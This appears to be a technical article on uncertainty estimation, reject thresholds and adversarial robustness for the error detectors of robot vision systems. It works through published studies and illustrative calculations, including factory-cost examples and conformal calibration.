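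Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers leave it on during use, so a single network gives a slightly different answer on each pass over the same image.

Suppose there are two labels and two passes. For one image, both passes give each label a score of 0.5. For another, the first pass gives *screw* a score of 1 and the second gives *noscrew* a score of 1. Both images have average scores of 0.5 and 0.5, so the entropy of the average is 0.69 for each. Mutual information is this entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes, so it is 0 for the first image and 0.69 for the second. The first result could come from a screw too blurred for anyone to identify. The second suggests that the training images were not enough to determine the label, and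 that more of them might be.

Disagreement between networks cannot reveal an error that they all share. This is a serious limitation against attacks, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that different digit classifiers often chose the same wrong digit. In the blotch tests on the laptop cell's screw networks, however, hardly any blotch designed for origSCDM also fooled fixtureSCDM, so running the two side by side would have exposed nearly all of those errors. An attacker who knew about both networks could still search for a blotch that fools both.

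Several final layers can share one set of internal features, which takes less compute than running separate networks. Kalita and Singh got an AUROC of 0.854 with five final layers sharing features and 0.851 with one final layer. They didn't test ensembles of separate networks, whose features can differ.

The Danish Technological Institute and its research partners tried dropout on the robot that removes stickers from used laptops. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* covers six of the institute's object detectors: two versions each of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, plus SSD300 and SSDLite. The researchers added dropout layers to the trained networks and ran each image 20 times. A clustering program then grouped the boxes that belonged to the same object, and the researchers calculated five measures for each group:

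- Variation ratio is the share of detections whose label differs from the most common one.
- Entropy describes how widely the average scores spread over *sticker*, *logo* and *background*.
- Mutual information is the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement between passes.
- Total variance adds up the variances of the box's four coordinates.
- Predictive surface is the average area over which each corner of the box moves between passes.

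The two box measures are useful for a robot because they concern the target's position. If three passes put a box's left edge at columns 96, 100 and 104, the edge adds 16 to the total variance, even if all three passes give the same label with full confidence.

The researchers tested the networks on 150 photographs from the institute and 300 pictures from two image generators. The variation ratio stayed below 0.015, so the label almost never changed between passes and the measure gave hardly any warning. The other measures were mostly higher on images with less accurate detections. The rank correlation between accuracy and entropy ranged from −0.16 to −0.53, where −1 would mean that entropy always rose as accuracy fell. For the two box measures, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.48 on five of the object detectors and was not significant on SSD300. These correlations could help a team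 decide which laptops to photograph next, but they are weak grounds for stopping the robot arm at a particular sticker.

Part of the weakness may come from how the researchers combined the numbers. They averaged each measure over all the objects in an image, so one doubtful sticker can go unnoticed among four clear ones. They also used only the passes that found the object. If 8 of 20 passes find a sticker and agree about it, the sticker counts as certain, although the other 12 passes missed it. An engineer could treat a low number of passes that find an object as a separate warning.

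For the adversarial test, the researchers made ten altered versions of each image with a gradient attack designed to change the label of every object. They reported the results as combined robustness scores. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the average uncertainty over the original and altered images, minus the average change in uncertainty between them. RetinaNet's second version did best.

However, a high uncertainty score means only that a network's uncertainty stays low under attack, which is good if its answers stay right and dangerous if they don't. On the institute's photographs, a matching score for accuracy was close to 1 for four of the six networks, so the attack barely reduced their accuracy. This left few attack errors to catch in those networks, and the study doesn't establish that dropout uncertainty flags attacked images.

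Twenty passes at 5 milliseconds each (an illustrative figure) would take a tenth of a second, which is acceptable if the arm takes several seconds per sticker. Software could save some of this time by computing the layers before the first dropout layer only once, since their output is the same in every pass.

### Distance from the training images

A network can also be wrong because an image is unlike anything in its training set. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) was an early study of this problem in robot vision. It used the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which learns new objects when a person holds them up and names them.

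The iCub has too little computing power to retrain a deep network for every new object. It therefore runs each 128 by 128 pixel image through a network already trained on ImageNet and takes 4,096 numbers, called deep features, from the network's second-to-last layer. Only a small classifier that uses these features as input learns the new objects.

The dataset contained about 20,000 images of 28 objects, recorded on four days. The objects were of seven kinds, such as cups and plates, with four examples of each. The classifier on top used one support vector machine (SVM) per object. Each SVM gives a positive score to images on its object's side of a boundary and a negative score to the rest. The robot chooses the object with the highest score.

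The score of a linear SVM can keep rising as an image's features move away from the boundary, even where there are no training images. Melis and colleagues instead used an SVM based on radial basis functions, whose score has the form

$$f_k(z) = \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma \|z - z_i\|^2} + b_k$$

Here $z$ stands for the features of the new image and $z_i$ for those of a stored training image. The weight $a_i$ is positive for images of object $k$ and negative for images of other objects. Each exponential is close to 1 near its stored image and close to 0 far from it, so the score is close to the constant $b_k$ when the new image is far from every stored image. The robot accepts the highest-scoring label only if its score is positive. Otherwise it rejects the image and can ask a person.

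Suppose, for illustration, that every $b_k$ is −0.5. For an image close to several stored pictures of a cup, the exponential terms might add 0.8, giving a score of 0.3, so the robot answers *cup*. An image far from every stored picture scores about −0.5 for all 28 objects, and the robot rejects it.

The researchers then attacked the system with full knowledge of the deep network and the SVMs. The attack altered each image to raise the score of a wrong object relative to the right one, within a limit on the L2 size of the change. They tested 100 images of each of the 28 objects, and 100 of each object in an easier set of seven. As the limit grew, the linear and radial versions without rejection lost accuracy at similar rates. With rejection, accuracy fell more slowly in most tests.

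With rejection, accuracy rose at the smallest perturbations. Melis and colleagues suggest that a slight change moves an image's features straight into an empty region, where the rule rejects it. They presumably counted rejecting an attacked image as a success and rejecting a clean one as an error, which would explain how accuracy rose above its starting value.

If larger changes to the image are allowed, the attack can push the features past the empty region and in among the training images of another object. The SVM for that object then gives a positive score. If the 4,096 features match those of a real cup, no rule based on them alone can separate the two images. A stricter cut-off made the attack harder but also rejected more unaltered images. Melis and colleagues concluded that the remaining weakness was in the deep network, and that fixing it would mean retraining it to keep its features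 stable.

They also measured how far the features moved when an image changed by an L2 distance of 10. Random noise moved them by 0.022 on average and adversarial noise by 2.386, about 108 times as far. For a single linear score on an image with 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values, the ratio would be √49,152 ≈ 222. A smaller ratio is expected here because a distance over 4,096 features responds to many directions at once. The comparison shows how sensitive the network is, but if the distance is on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could not use a change this small in practice. It averages only about 0.045 of a step per value, which an ordinary image file can't store.

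In another test, the attack changed only the pixels on a detergent bottle's label, as a sticker would. The attack still worked, though the change was more visible. The researchers didn't print the sticker.

Kalita and Singh found the opposite trend using the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's features with the centre of the nearest class and gives more weight to directions in which real images vary little. Its AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones rose from 0.72 at a maximum perturbation of 2/255 to 0.88 at 8/255, so larger attacks were easier to detect. A likely reason is that the attacks had different objectives. PGD only increases the classifier's error, which can move the features past the other class into an empty region of feature space. The iCub attack increased scores that are highest near training images, so it moved the features towards those images. A good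 result against PGD therefore doesn't show that a distance check would stop an attacker who aims for the middle of another class.

For ordinary mistakes, distance is usually a weaker guide than confidence. Gogulapati measured the distance from each image's features to the centre of its predicted class. Wrong predictions were further away on average, but distance had an AUROC of only 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence. Confusions between cats and dogs made up 133 of the 708 errors, and such an image may be close to the training images of both classes.

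Combining the scores made error detection worse. When Gogulapati fitted one formula to confidence, entropy and distance, the AUROC was 0.881, and the 5,000 most trusted answers contained 34 errors instead of 8. This was one training run with a very simple distance measure, and a better measure might improve the result. Computing the combined score took 0.008 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.27 for the network itself, so it adds little to the run time.

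### Comparing heat maps to find missed defects

Explanation methods produce heat maps of the image regions that influenced a network's answer. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these methods to check classifiers that sort photographs of industrial parts into good and defective. The aim was to catch missed defects, where the network passes a defective part.

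Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each label. It weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the label's raw score depends on them. FullGrad combines gradients from all the layers, and in these tests its map was almost the same for either label. FullGrad tends to highlight anything that stands out from the background.

If the network has missed a defect, FullGrad and the Grad-CAM map for *defective* should both highlight it. On a good part they should have less in common. Dong and colleagues turned each map into a black-and-white region and compared the regions by IoU:

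$$\Delta\text{IoU} = \text{IoU}(\text{Grad-CAM}_{\text{defective}},\, \text{FullGrad}) - \text{IoU}(\text{Grad-CAM}_{\text{good}},\, \text{FullGrad})$$

If the two overlaps are 0.6 and 0.1 (illustrative values), the difference is 0.5. A difference above 0.2 counts as suspicious, and a person would then inspect the part.

Some defects were too faint for this, so the researchers added an enhancement step that works like an attack in reverse. Before making the maps, it slightly changes the image twice, each time in the direction that raises the score for *defective*. This strengthens the traces of a real defect, but it could also make a harmless scratch look more like a defect.

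They tested the method on two public datasets, KolektorSDD and the larger KolektorSDD2. The table shows how many correctly passed good parts each method flagged and how many missed defects it caught:

| Dataset and network | Method | Good parts flagged | Missed defects caught | Good parts flagged per defect caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KolektorSDD, VGG16 | Heat maps | 21 of 105 | 1 of 1 | 21 |
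| KolektorSDD2, VGG16 | Confidence below 0.95 | 13 of 887 | 2 of 19 | 6.5 |
| KolektorSDD2, VGG16 | Heat maps | 64 of 887 | 10 of 19 | 6.4 |
| KolektorSDD2, VGG16 | Heat maps, enhanced | 468 of 887 | 17 of 19 | 28 |
| KolektorSDD2, VGG16 with attention | Heat maps | 118 of 881 | 10 of 14 | 12 |
| KolektorSDD2, VGG16 with attention | Heat maps, enhanced | 631 of 881 | 14 of 14 | 45 |

Dong and colleagues report 100% recall after enhancement for one of the two networks on KolektorSDD2, meaning that the method flagged all 14 defects the network had missed. To do this, it flagged 645 of the 895 parts that the network had passed, or 72%. Flagging that many at random would catch all 14 only about 1% of the time, so the maps do carry information. But a factory that had to inspect 72% of its passed parts by hand would save little labour. Because the test included only 14 missed defects, the share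 of missed defects that the method would fail to flag could still be as high as 19% (95% upper limit).

The comparison with confidence is less favourable to heat maps than it first appears. On KolektorSDD2 without enhancement, confidence caught 2 missed defects and the heat maps caught 10, but both flagged about six good parts per defect caught. Dong and colleagues tried only one confidence cut-off. A higher one would have flagged more parts and might have caught as many defects as the heat maps at the same ratio. The heat maps also require several gradient calculations per image and full access to the network's parameters.

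The paper wrongly calls this "the first method to proactively identify potentially erroneous network outputs". The iCub's rejection rule did the same in 2017, and Gogulapati traces the reject option back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, which long predates deep networks.

Dong and colleagues distinguish their task from uncertainty estimation because they look for errors that the network makes with high confidence. Looking for such errors was not new either. *RAT* (2025) starts from the same problem and proposes scoring each prediction by its robust radius, which is how much the image must change before the predicted label changes. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) scores predictions using concepts that people can understand. Comparing these two kinds of heat map to find missed defects may well be new, but that is a much narrower claim.

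### Elaborate scores against plain confidence

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* cites a 2023 comparison in which the highest softmax score was still the best choice across many datasets and network designs. Newer evidence mostly supports this for ordinary images. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps plain confidence as its score but changes the training to make the network overconfident less often.

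Kalita and Singh ran one of the broadest recent tests, with 201 evaluations of classifiers on photographs and eye scans. Their own score measures whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a 2-degree rotation, slight blur or JPEG compression. It takes seven passes per image and was 8 to 15 times slower than a single pass. On unaltered images, it was worse than confidence at detecting errors in every family of networks. In one large group, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence.

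They also explain why it lost. Take the raw numbers 4, 2 and 1 again, where the margin is 2. To change the label, a perturbation has to close that gap, and the smallest change that does so lowers the first number by 1 and raises the second by 1. The length of this change is √2. In general, a change $\Delta$ in the raw numbers can flip the label only if

$$\text{margin} \leq \sqrt{2}\;\|\Delta\|_2$$

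The labels that flip are therefore mostly those with small margins, which the software can compute from the first pass. Repeated passes add little to this, because wrong predictions hardly moved further than right ones with the same margin. The size of the movement separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.515.

A wrong answer can also be stable. In the eye-scan data, one disease made up 8% of the training images but 25% of the test images. A ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of its cases, and the wrong answers were as stable as any others. Across all the networks tested, correcting the networks' raw outputs for the new class frequencies raised the share of these cases recognised from 14% to 53%. A screw network trained on very few holders could fail in the same way, and repeating the prediction would not reveal the error.

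One of the extra-pass methods, averaging the predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image, did beat plain confidence. Its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.920 for one pass, in 14 classifiers trained fully on CIFAR-10. In a second group of 13 classifiers, both methods scored 0.865. The gain probably comes from a better estimate of confidence, because measuring disagreement between the copies did worse than plain confidence.

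Elaborate scores can help more when conditions change. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur alone was the most useful of the six changes because it removes some of the noise, so a label that depended on the noise tends to change. But when Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score on clean images only, the gain on noisy images shrank to 0.009. An engineer would need labelled examples of the expected disturbance to benefit much.

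Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report the most consistent improvement. They argue that most feature distances duplicate the information in confidence, because both mainly reflect how well the classes are separated. Their method therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, which leaves 256 directions for a network with 768 features. It then measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.

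To combine this distance with confidence, they convert each into a percentile. The percentile $s_r$ is the share of correct validation images that lie further out than the new one, and $s_m$ is the equivalent for confidence. The final score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

with the weight $w$ chosen on ordinary images. With $w$ = 0.8 (an illustrative value), an image that is average on both counts scores −0.69. If its confidence is average but only 2% of correct images lie further out, it scores −1.34 and becomes more suspicious.

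This score ranked predictions at least as well as confidence in 382 of 385 tests on changed images. The worst loss was tiny, but so were many of the gains. In a comparison of two versions of the same network, the AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version whose confidence was a weaker guide and by 0.08 for the other. The method also needs at least 100 correctly classified training images per class, which a screw network may not have for rare parts.

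Under attack, other scores clearly beat confidence. Kalita and Singh measured how well several of them told clean images from images attacked with PGD:

| Score | Passes per image | AUROC at 2/255 | AUROC at 4/255 | AUROC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Consistency under six mild changes | 7 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
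| Movement of features under the same changes | 7 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The attacker in these tests ignored the scores, but an attacker who took them into account could try to keep them normal. All the classifiers were trained on small photographs, so the figures may differ for a network trained on images of screws.

For a robot cell, plain confidence is the sensible starting point for detecting ordinary errors, and a more elaborate score is worth using only if it performs better on the cell's own images. If the system must also detect attacks, the software can compute a feature-based score as well and raise an alarm when either score is suspicious. Keeping the two scores separate avoids the loss that Gogulapati found when merging them, but the false alarms from both add up.

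## Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers turn a score into a decision by choosing a threshold. If a higher score means a more doubtful prediction, lowering the threshold lets fewer errors through but stops the arm more often.

### One day of picks

Coverage and selective risk measure the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions that the software accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted ones.

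Suppose a robot makes 10,000 picks a day, and 1% of the predictions behind them are wrong. Suppose also that its error detector flags 95% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Accepted | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 94.1%. The selective risk is 5 in 9,410, or 0.05%, compared with 1% without the error detector. If the robot loses one pick per alarm, its throughput falls by 5.9%. Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are real, so a person who responds to them will find nothing wrong about five times out of six.

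If the team improves the network so that errors become ten times rarer, the same error detector prevents an average of 9.5 of the 10 daily errors, down from 95, but still flags about 500 correct predictions. Fewer than 2% of its 509 alarms are real, and the loss of throughput hardly changes, at 5.1%. To get back to 16% real alarms, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% without catching fewer errors.

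Each threshold gives one point on a risk-coverage curve. To draw the whole curve, a tester sorts the test predictions by score, from most to least trusted, and calculates the error rate among the first 10%, the first 20% and so on. When the software accepts every prediction, the error rate equals the network's ordinary error rate. A useless score gives a flat line at that level, while a perfect score keeps the error rate at zero until the software has accepted every correct prediction. Real scores give curves between these two.

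### Chow's rule

If the team can put a price on errors and stops, it can calculate where to stop. Let a wrong pick cost $c_e$, a stop cost $c_r$ and a correct pick nothing. If a prediction is wrong with probability $q$, acting on it costs $q\,c_e$ on average, while stopping costs $c_r$ either way. The software should therefore reject the prediction when

$$q > \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

This is Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual form, in which an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $c$, and the classifier rejects when its highest class probability is at most $1-c$. If the loss from a stop is a fifth of the loss from an error, then $c = 0.2$ and the robot should act only when the predicted label's probability is above 0.8.

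Suppose, for illustration, that a stop costs €0.50 of someone's time and a wrong pick costs €20 in damage. The software should then stop whenever the chance of an error exceeds 2.5%. Likewise, an error detector saves money only if more than 2.5% of its alarms are real. With 100 errors a day, the detector reduces the daily cost from €2,000 to €395. With 10 errors a day, fewer than 2.5% of its alarms are real, and the daily cost rises from €200 to about €265. In that case, the team would do better to raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

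Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error, but a network's confidence is often too high to give this probability accurately. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes the rule as inappropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates from data. The costs of errors and rejections can also be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of assigning a cost to a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver.

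A team can avoid both problems by setting a limit on errors or stops instead of a price. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. If the requirement allows one casing strike in 1,000 screws, the team fixes the selective risk and looks for the threshold with the highest coverage. If the production line can tolerate only 300 stops a day, the team fixes the coverage and looks for the lowest risk.

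### Certifying the error rate among accepted predictions

A threshold that just meets the target on the team's own test images will often miss it on new ones, because the team chose it partly for its luck on those images. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It sorts labelled calibration images by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. For each one, it counts the $m$ accepted images and the $k$ errors among them, and finds the error rate $b$ that solves

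$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta'$$

The upper limit $b$ on the selective risk is the error rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is $\delta'$. With no errors, this gives $(1-b)^m = \delta'$, the formula for failure-free trials. The method tries several thresholds, so it divides the permitted chance of a false claim among them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated a CIFAR-10 classifier on about 5,000 images. For a target error rate of 1%, their threshold accepted 78.6% of a separate test set, with an error rate of 0.92% among the accepted images. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%. They claim 99.9% certainty that the true error rate stays below each target, but their published figures don't seem to support that. The figures for the 1% target correspond to about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. With those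 numbers, their equation gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%.

Guaranteeing a low error rate with a small calibration set means rejecting many predictions. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and required the error limits for all of them to hold together with 95% certainty. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the best threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images. Only 2.05% of these were wrong, so the threshold rejected more predictions than the target required. With 250 images, no threshold on feature distance, or on the score that combined it with confidence and entropy, could guarantee the 5% target. Because all 315 limits must hold together, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images without an error, whereas 59 would be enough for a single threshold chosen in advance.

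The robot with 10,000 picks a day has a selective risk of about 0.05%. To certify that this risk is below 0.1%, the team would typically have to check about 12,000 accepted picks, even if it tested only one threshold.

### Limiting false alarms with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from calibration data without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. To limit false alarms to 1%, the team collects the scores of 999 correctly handled images and places the threshold at the 990th smallest. If the next correct image comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among the old scores and itself. Only the top ten ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000. For $n$ calibration images and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

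$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. For any one set of 999 images, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The rate varies more with smaller sets. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and a limit of 5%, which puts the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores. With so few runs, the true rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%.

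A robot that checks many images during one movement needs a further step, because each check can raise a false alarm. If each of 100 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of good runs would trigger at least one. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which studies a two-armed robot, therefore takes the highest score from each calibration run and sets the threshold on those scores, so that the limit on false alarms applies to whole runs.

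None of this limits the number of missed errors. A score unrelated to errors would also keep false alarms to 1%, but it would catch only about 1% of the errors.

### Limiting missed errors

To limit missed errors, the team has to calibrate on real errors. Suppose it has collected 19 and sets the alarm to go off at or above their lowest score. A new error of the same kind then has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all 19 and being missed. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to driver warnings and robot grasping. The method needed only about $1/\epsilon$ unsafe cases to limit the miss rate to $\epsilon$, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 1% in many of the tests.

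Collecting even 19 errors can take a long time. At an error rate of 1%, someone has to check about 1,900 picks to find them, and at 0.1%, about 19,000. The team could provoke errors with artificial blotches instead, but the limit would then apply to errors of that kind, not to those that occur in normal operation.

The guarantee again holds only on average. To be 95% confident that an error detector misses fewer than 5% of errors, the team would need to test it on 59 errors that were not used to set the threshold, and the detector would have to catch them all. Luo and colleagues also point out that misses may come in clusters. This matters little to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but more to the owner of a large fleet. A robot cell is more like the fleet, because a batch of laptops with an unfamiliar screw could make the detector miss the same error all day.

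*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) multiplies the miss rate by the frequency of errors to get the overall chance of an error without a warning. For the robot in the example, that is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or the same 5 undetected errors in 10,000 picks. The paper also notes that a stricter limit on misses can lead to more false alarms.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limit both missed failures and false alarms. Their error detector uses a vision-language-action model's internal values, and an alarm counts as catching a failure only if it comes no later than the failure. They calibrate the detector by searching for thresholds that meet both limits with a chosen level of certainty. Such a threshold may not exist if the detector's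 score is poor and both limits are strict.

### When new images differ from the calibration images

All these guarantees assume that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A new lamp, a scratched lens or a different colour of screw can break this assumption, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that hardware wear and sensor drift also break it.

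Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the effect on photographs. They used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to set thresholds for a selective risk of 15%. The risk stayed close to or below the target on ordinary test images but exceeded it as they corrupted the images more heavily. Podolinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern with robots. On tasks like those in the calibration data, both limits held in every run of their procedure that produced a certified threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of such runs, although the figure for rival methods was at most 21%.

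Some changes show up in the number of alarms. The robot in the example raises about 590 a day, and chance alone would typically change that number by about 24 either way. A day with 700 alarms therefore suggests that something has changed.

Other changes barely affect the number of alarms. Suppose a new type of screw causes 100 extra errors a day, all with scores below the threshold. The error detector still raises about 585 alarms a day, but undetected errors rise from 5 to 105. To notice this, someone has to check accepted picks too. In a random sample of 200 accepted picks a day, the chance of finding at least one error would rise from about 10% to about 90%. After finding the cause, the team has to collect new calibration images that include the new screw.

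### Guarantees that allow for an attacker

An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. Research on such attacks mostly covers standard conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A robot could act when the set has only one label and stop otherwise. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible perturbations can make the set omit the correct label far more often than the chosen probability allows.

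Attack-aware versions calculate how much a perturbation up to a stated size could have changed the scores, and keep every label that might have been in the set if the image had not been perturbed. This makes the sets larger, so the robot would stop more often. The calculation can also be slow. Many versions use randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and works out how much a perturbation could change each label's share of the votes.

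Several recent methods reduce this burden. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy, but the guarantee fails if the attacker knows the noise in advance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks that limit how much a given change in the image can change the output. Its method can also calculate how far an ordinary conformal guarantee could fall under attack, for all attack strengths at once. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) calibrates on attacked images instead. In the experiments, a suitable calibration attack kept the guarantee within a chosen tolerance over a range of attack strengths.

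*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies the idea directly to the decision to accept or reject. It replaces a slow check based on randomised smoothing with a faster one, calibrated so that for at most 5% of images, on average, an attack changes the label and the check still accepts the image. The table shows the results for ImageNet photographs.

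| Check | Images accepted | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap check alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap check, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

At 5 milliseconds per pass (an illustrative figure), the faster check would reduce the time per image from 10 seconds to about a quarter of a second. That is fast enough for a robot, but the robot would have to stop for 44% of images like these. The guarantee also covers only perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.14. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 12.2, 87 times as large, so the guarantee would not cover stickers or most of the attacks that researchers usually test. Acceptance means only that the attack has not changed the label, which may already have been wrong. The 5% is about 100 times the selective risk of the robot in the example.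 It is also an average over calibration sets, so the figure for a particular set can be higher.

### Why AUROC can mislead

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks wrong predictions against correct ones, so it doesn't depend on how common errors are. If errors drop from 100 a day to 10, the error detector in the example keeps the same AUROC, but the share of its alarms that flag real errors falls from 16% to 2%.

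Jaeger and colleagues criticised AUROC because it ignores how many errors the network makes. Some error detectors require changes to the network's training, so different detectors are tested on different sets of errors, and a network that makes many obvious errors can get a higher AUROC. Suppose network A makes 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, with an AUROC of 0.90. Network B makes the same 100 errors and another 200 that are so obvious that the detector's score ranks them all correctly. Network B is worse, but its AUROC is higher, at (100 × 0.90 + 200 × 1)/300 = 0.97.

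They recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead, which reflects both the network's accuracy and the ranking. By this measure, plain confidence was again hard to beat, though rounding can worsen its results. In 32-bit arithmetic, many high confidences round to exactly 1, so their order is lost. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of one CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.86 to 0.95.

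*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) showed that AURC gives too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence. Among 10,000 predictions, an error at the top of the confidence ranking adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, the most confident errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, and these errors gave the worse of two methods the better AURC.

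Their alternative, AUGRC, counts undetected errors as a share of all predictions, not just the accepted ones, and averages this share over all levels of coverage. An error at the top of the ranking then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For a network with accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Lower AUGRC values are better. Network A gets 0.0010 and network B gets 0.0014, so AUGRC correctly ranks A above B. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

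Later work has also found limits to AUGRC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when a team compares scores for a network it has already chosen, because the accuracy is the same for every score and both measures therefore rank the scores identically. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) reports that the numerical method used to calculate the area can change the result of a comparison.

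Any such average also includes thresholds that a factory would never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method with a good average over all levels of coverage can still do worse at the level that matters. Suppose a second error detector catches 85% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 95% at a rate of 20%. If straight lines join the known points, its AUROC is 0.95, the same as for the first detector, the one in the example. To catch 95 of the 100 daily errors, the second detector would raise 1,980 false alarms, compared with 495 for the first. But if the factory can handle only about 200 false alarms a day, the second would catch 85 errors and the first only 38.

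## Testing the error detector against an attacker who knows it

A detection rate measured at a given threshold holds only for errors like those in the test. An attacker who knows the error detector can look for errors that it accepts. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence or error detector and aims to defeat it.

### Fooling the network and the error detector together

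To get past an error detector, an adversarial example must be accepted as well as misclassified:

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad s(x+\delta) \leq \tau$$

Here $f$ gives the network's label, $y$ is the correct label, $s$ is the suspicion score and $\tau$ is the threshold above which the alarm goes off.

Ordinary attacks such as projected gradient descent optimize only for a wrong label. Suppose the error detector gives clean images a score of about 0.2 and images from an ordinary attack about 0.9, with a threshold of 0.5 (illustrative values). It catches every attacked image, so the tester records a detection rate of 100%. But the same perturbation budget may also allow a misclassified image with a score of 0.3, which the ordinary attack does not search for. An adaptive attack searches for such an image by optimizing for both a wrong label and a low score. Testing another 10,000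 images from the ordinary attack would not reveal this weakness.

Gradient masking can hinder this search too, and make an error detector look more robust than it is.

### Ten methods that failed a second test

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven recent papers. The attack searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label. If a detection method worked, the attacker would need a much larger change.

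The first test used an attacker who didn't know that the error detector existed. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers had reported, mostly because the designers had used weaker attacks. When the attacker knew everything about the method, including its parameters, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows some of the results.

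| Method | Data | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Extra change needed by an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 10% |
| Second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 34% |
| Disagreement between dropout passes | MNIST | 75% | 80% |
| Disagreement between dropout passes | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About five times the usual change |

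The second network had detected 99% of the images from simpler attacks, but the methods that relied on another network were the least effective overall, probably because an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool another as well.

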